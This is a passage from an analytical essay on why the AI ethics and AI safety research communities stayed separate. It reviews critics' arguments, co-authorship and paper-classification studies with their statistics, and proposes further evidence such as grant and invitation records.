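The communities' separate institutions predated the published criticism. When Baum (2016) told readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 6 October 2016 that AI experts were divided over superintelligence, the two communities had already been meeting separately for almost two years. But published criticism doesn't record what people said in private. Neglect, as well as hostility, could have helped separate the communities. Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that some people on the long-term side, including Nick Bostrom, had suggested that their problems were far more important than any near-term concern.

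An older hostility came from a third group, the presentists. Baum traces them to the "AI winter", a period of disappointment after early researchers had promised human-level machines and failed to build them. Most researchers moved to narrower problems, and many came to fear that talk of human-level AI would damage their reputations. That could help explain why MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute developed outside computer science departments. It doesn't explain why they had so little contact with lawyers and sociologists, who had no such reputation to protect.

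Ng and Etzioni also belonged to this third group rather than the fairness community. Etzioni cited a survey in which most experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the danger yet. They also think the belief in two opposing camps had made that disagreement harder to notice, which would mean that the separation was causing some of the hostility.

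Hostility may still have kept the communities apart after they formed. Bristow and colleagues list grievances from both sides, mostly from public arguments in 2023. Fairness researchers complained that safety researchers treated their work as "pet issues" and ignored their expertise. Safety researchers complained of being mocked instead of answered, for example by people who called language models "spicy autocorrect". The effect of hostility before 2020 is harder to see. Crawford criticised the safety community in June 2016 and spoke at its conference seven months later, so her public criticism didn't immediately end contact.

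Communities can also stay apart without a quarrel. In a comparison for the University of York, Francis Rhys Ward found that safety engineers and researchers worried about superintelligence differed in their methods and interests. Ward wanted the two groups to learn from each other.

### Were there ever two camps?

Bristow and colleagues call the division between AI ethics and AI safety a "false binary". They argue that many people don't match the common description of either side. Someone can fear human extinction and also believe that companies exploit that fear for publicity. People also disagree about whether intelligence is measurable, whether developers should publish powerful models and whether AI companies have too much power, and their answers don't always follow the supposed division. Many others belong to neither side, including open source developers, security specialists and "accelerationists",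 who want AI to develop faster.

The labels have also changed. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute recalls that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, apparently to make work on extinction risk more respectable by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. Some people then classed fairness as "short-term safety".

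Several researchers close to the safety community have also questioned the split. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the two Cambridge centres, described "two seemingly separate communities" in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) and argued that seeing their subjects as disconnected was a mistake. *Bridging the gap* refers to an "alleged 'gulf'" and proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, one person might support outside audits of AI companies to expose discrimination, and another to get early warning of a dangerous system.

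In a 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender objected that the word "schism" implies the two groups were once one. Her objection fits the record of 2013, when the groups already had different members and institutions. There may therefore have been no event that drove them apart, and it is more useful to ask why they didn't come together later.

If the two communities were not clearly distinct, many people would have belonged to both or to neither. Many did belong to neither, since most papers at the first two AI, Ethics, and Society conferences were about subjects other than fairness or safety. The attendance lists show that far fewer people belonged to both.

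These findings are compatible because Bristow and colleagues mainly write about opinions, while the lists record who met whom. Opinions about AI can vary along dozens of lines even if two groups of people go to different conferences. The stronger claim that there were no separate groups at all would be much harder to defend.

### What two large studies of papers found

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They compiled lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, kept the papers that matched at least one term, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched terms from only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. By this measure, 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and 9% were mixed.

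They then scored authors in the same way, left out those with only one paper, and drew a tie between any two who had written together. Besides their main result, that 83.1% of ties joined people in the same group, they report 73.5% for ties involving a safety author and 68.2% for those involving an ethics author. All three figures fit a network in which every 100 ties divide roughly like this:

| Tie | Number |
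|---|---|
| Safety author with safety author | 47 |
| Ethics author with ethics author | 36 |
| Safety author with ethics author | 17 |

Some ties would stay within a group even if people chose their co-authors at random. The 100 ties have 200 ends, of which $2\times 47+17=111$ belong to safety authors and $2\times 36+17=89$ to ethics authors. The expected share of same-group ties is therefore

$$\left(\frac{111}{200}\right)^2+\left(\frac{89}{200}\right)^2\approx 51\%$$

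The real figure is much higher, but the method accounts for part of the difference. When two people write a safety paper together, its vocabulary counts towards both their scores, which makes them more likely to be placed in the same group. Someone who has used only safety terms can't have written with someone who has used only ethics terms, because the joint paper would appear in both people's records. The 17 ties between the groups must therefore involve people who had used both vocabularies, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned to the group they were closer to.

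The statistical checks don't remove this effect. They compare the real network with versions whose labels or ties were shuffled at random, which breaks the link between a joint paper and its authors' labels. A better check would label each person using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question. The separation would probably remain, but it might be smaller.

Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two groups. But that share was still 52.9% after the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of the concentration would exist in any network with a few very busy authors. The share of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps is clearer evidence of separation. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when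 the labels were random.

They conclude that the barriers are probably more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields share many themes. That is plausible, but they measured words and co-authors, not grants, friendships or training, any of which could produce the same network.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how papers in each field discuss the other, rather than who wrote them. The latest version of their study covers 3,555 papers. A language model read each available paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Scores of 3 or 4 counted as high.

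| Discusses the other field | Combines the fields' ideas | Category | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Little | Disengagement | 95.4% of the total |
| Little | A lot | Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 |
| A lot | A lot | Critical bridging | 59 |
| A lot | Little | Radical confrontation | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the papers themselves. Their agreement with the model was at first only 0.48 on the first question and 0.38 on the second, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found them persuasive. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are no longer an independent check of the model.

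About 1.5% of the ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 0.3% of the safety papers. Fairness researchers may have been more hostile, or just more willing to put their criticism in a conference paper. Safety researchers did much of their arguing on forums, which the study left out.

The study also provides a later test of whether the fields split because they worked on different problems. Both fields work on robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when its data changes or somebody attacks it. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness, but none of the 59 bridging papers did. Both bridging and confrontational papers were much more likely to discuss moral reasoning and whose values a system should follow. The two fields seem to engage with each other, and sometimes clash, more over values than over technical methods.

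This is weaker evidence about joint work than it appears, because a robustness paper by a fairness researcher and a safety researcher would count as disengaged if it never mentioned the relationship between their fields. To find out how common such papers are, someone would have to combine the two studies and look at both authors and subjects.

Neither study can show why the communities first separated. Roytburg and Miller exclude everything before 2020. The ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied begin in 2018, but the two conferences that published them had produced fewer than 200 papers by the end of 2019. By 2020 both communities already had their own jobs, funders and customs, and the public arguments that followed ChatGPT may have changed later behaviour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding and social differences may be the main causes of confrontation, but they didn't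 study either.

Both studies sorted papers into safety and ethics before measuring anything, so they can't test whether those were the right two groups. A researcher could instead run a clustering algorithm on the co-author network without those labels. Finding five clusters, or a division between mathematicians and social scientists, would make the sceptics' case much stronger.

### Which explanations can be true together

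Most of the explanations are compatible because they could apply at different times, some to how the separation began and others to why it lasted. People might have started with different problems, then found different funders, made friends at those funders' meetings and only later begun to quarrel.

The real disagreement is about what would have happened under different conditions. If the problems were too different, a shared fund in 2014 would have accomplished little. If the obstacles were money, venues and friendships, the same fund might have produced a single field. The two views also lead to different expectations about individual researchers:

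| Situation | If different problems kept people apart | If institutions and networks kept people apart |
|---|---|---|
| One funder supports both communities from the start | Little joint work | Much more joint work |
| Two people in different communities study the same technical question | They often collaborate | They seldom collaborate |
| A researcher moves to the other community's laboratory but keeps the same subject | Their co-authors change little | They gain co-authors from the new community |

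If disciplinary differences were the main cause of the separation, two mathematicians would collaborate more readily than a mathematician and a sociologist. The hostility explanation differs from the others mainly in timing. Hostility could have discouraged collaboration from 2016 onwards, but it can't have caused institutions that already existed by then unless people were hostile in private first.

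### What evidence would settle it

A network of co-authors from 2014 to 2019 would be the best place to start. It should include law reviews, workshop papers, technical reports and forum posts, because conference proceedings leave out much of both communities' early work. It also needs a comparison, such as how often language and computer vision researchers wrote papers together in the same years, since specialists in any two subjects usually work apart. A year-by-year version could show whether collaboration fell after the criticism of 2016 or had always been rare.

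Grant records could show whether money changed what people did. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition is especially promising because it turned down most of its applicants. Teams just above and just below the final cut-off were probably similar at the time. If the winners later wrote mostly with safety researchers and the rejected teams didn't, the grants probably contributed to the separation. To check this, researchers would need the institute to share its confidential scores and rejected proposals. Records from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative would be less useful because the initiative gave most of its money without an open competition.

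Invitation lists would show who declined as well as who came. If the organisers of the Puerto Rico, Asilomar and FAT/ML meetings never invited people from the other community, the cause could be ignorance, separate networks or deliberate exclusion. Hostility or a lack of interest would be more likely if many people were invited but declined.

Interviews could help explain those refusals and show whether people disliked each other before they said so in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that researchers have begun to study the safety community's culture up close, but that there is little similar work on AI ethics. Calo, Crawford, Weller and Meredith Whittaker all met both groups, so an interviewer could ask them whether people suggested joint projects at Asilomar and, if none followed, why not. Later arguments may have changed how everyone remembers the period, so emails from 2014 and 2015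 would be better evidence of when the hostility began.
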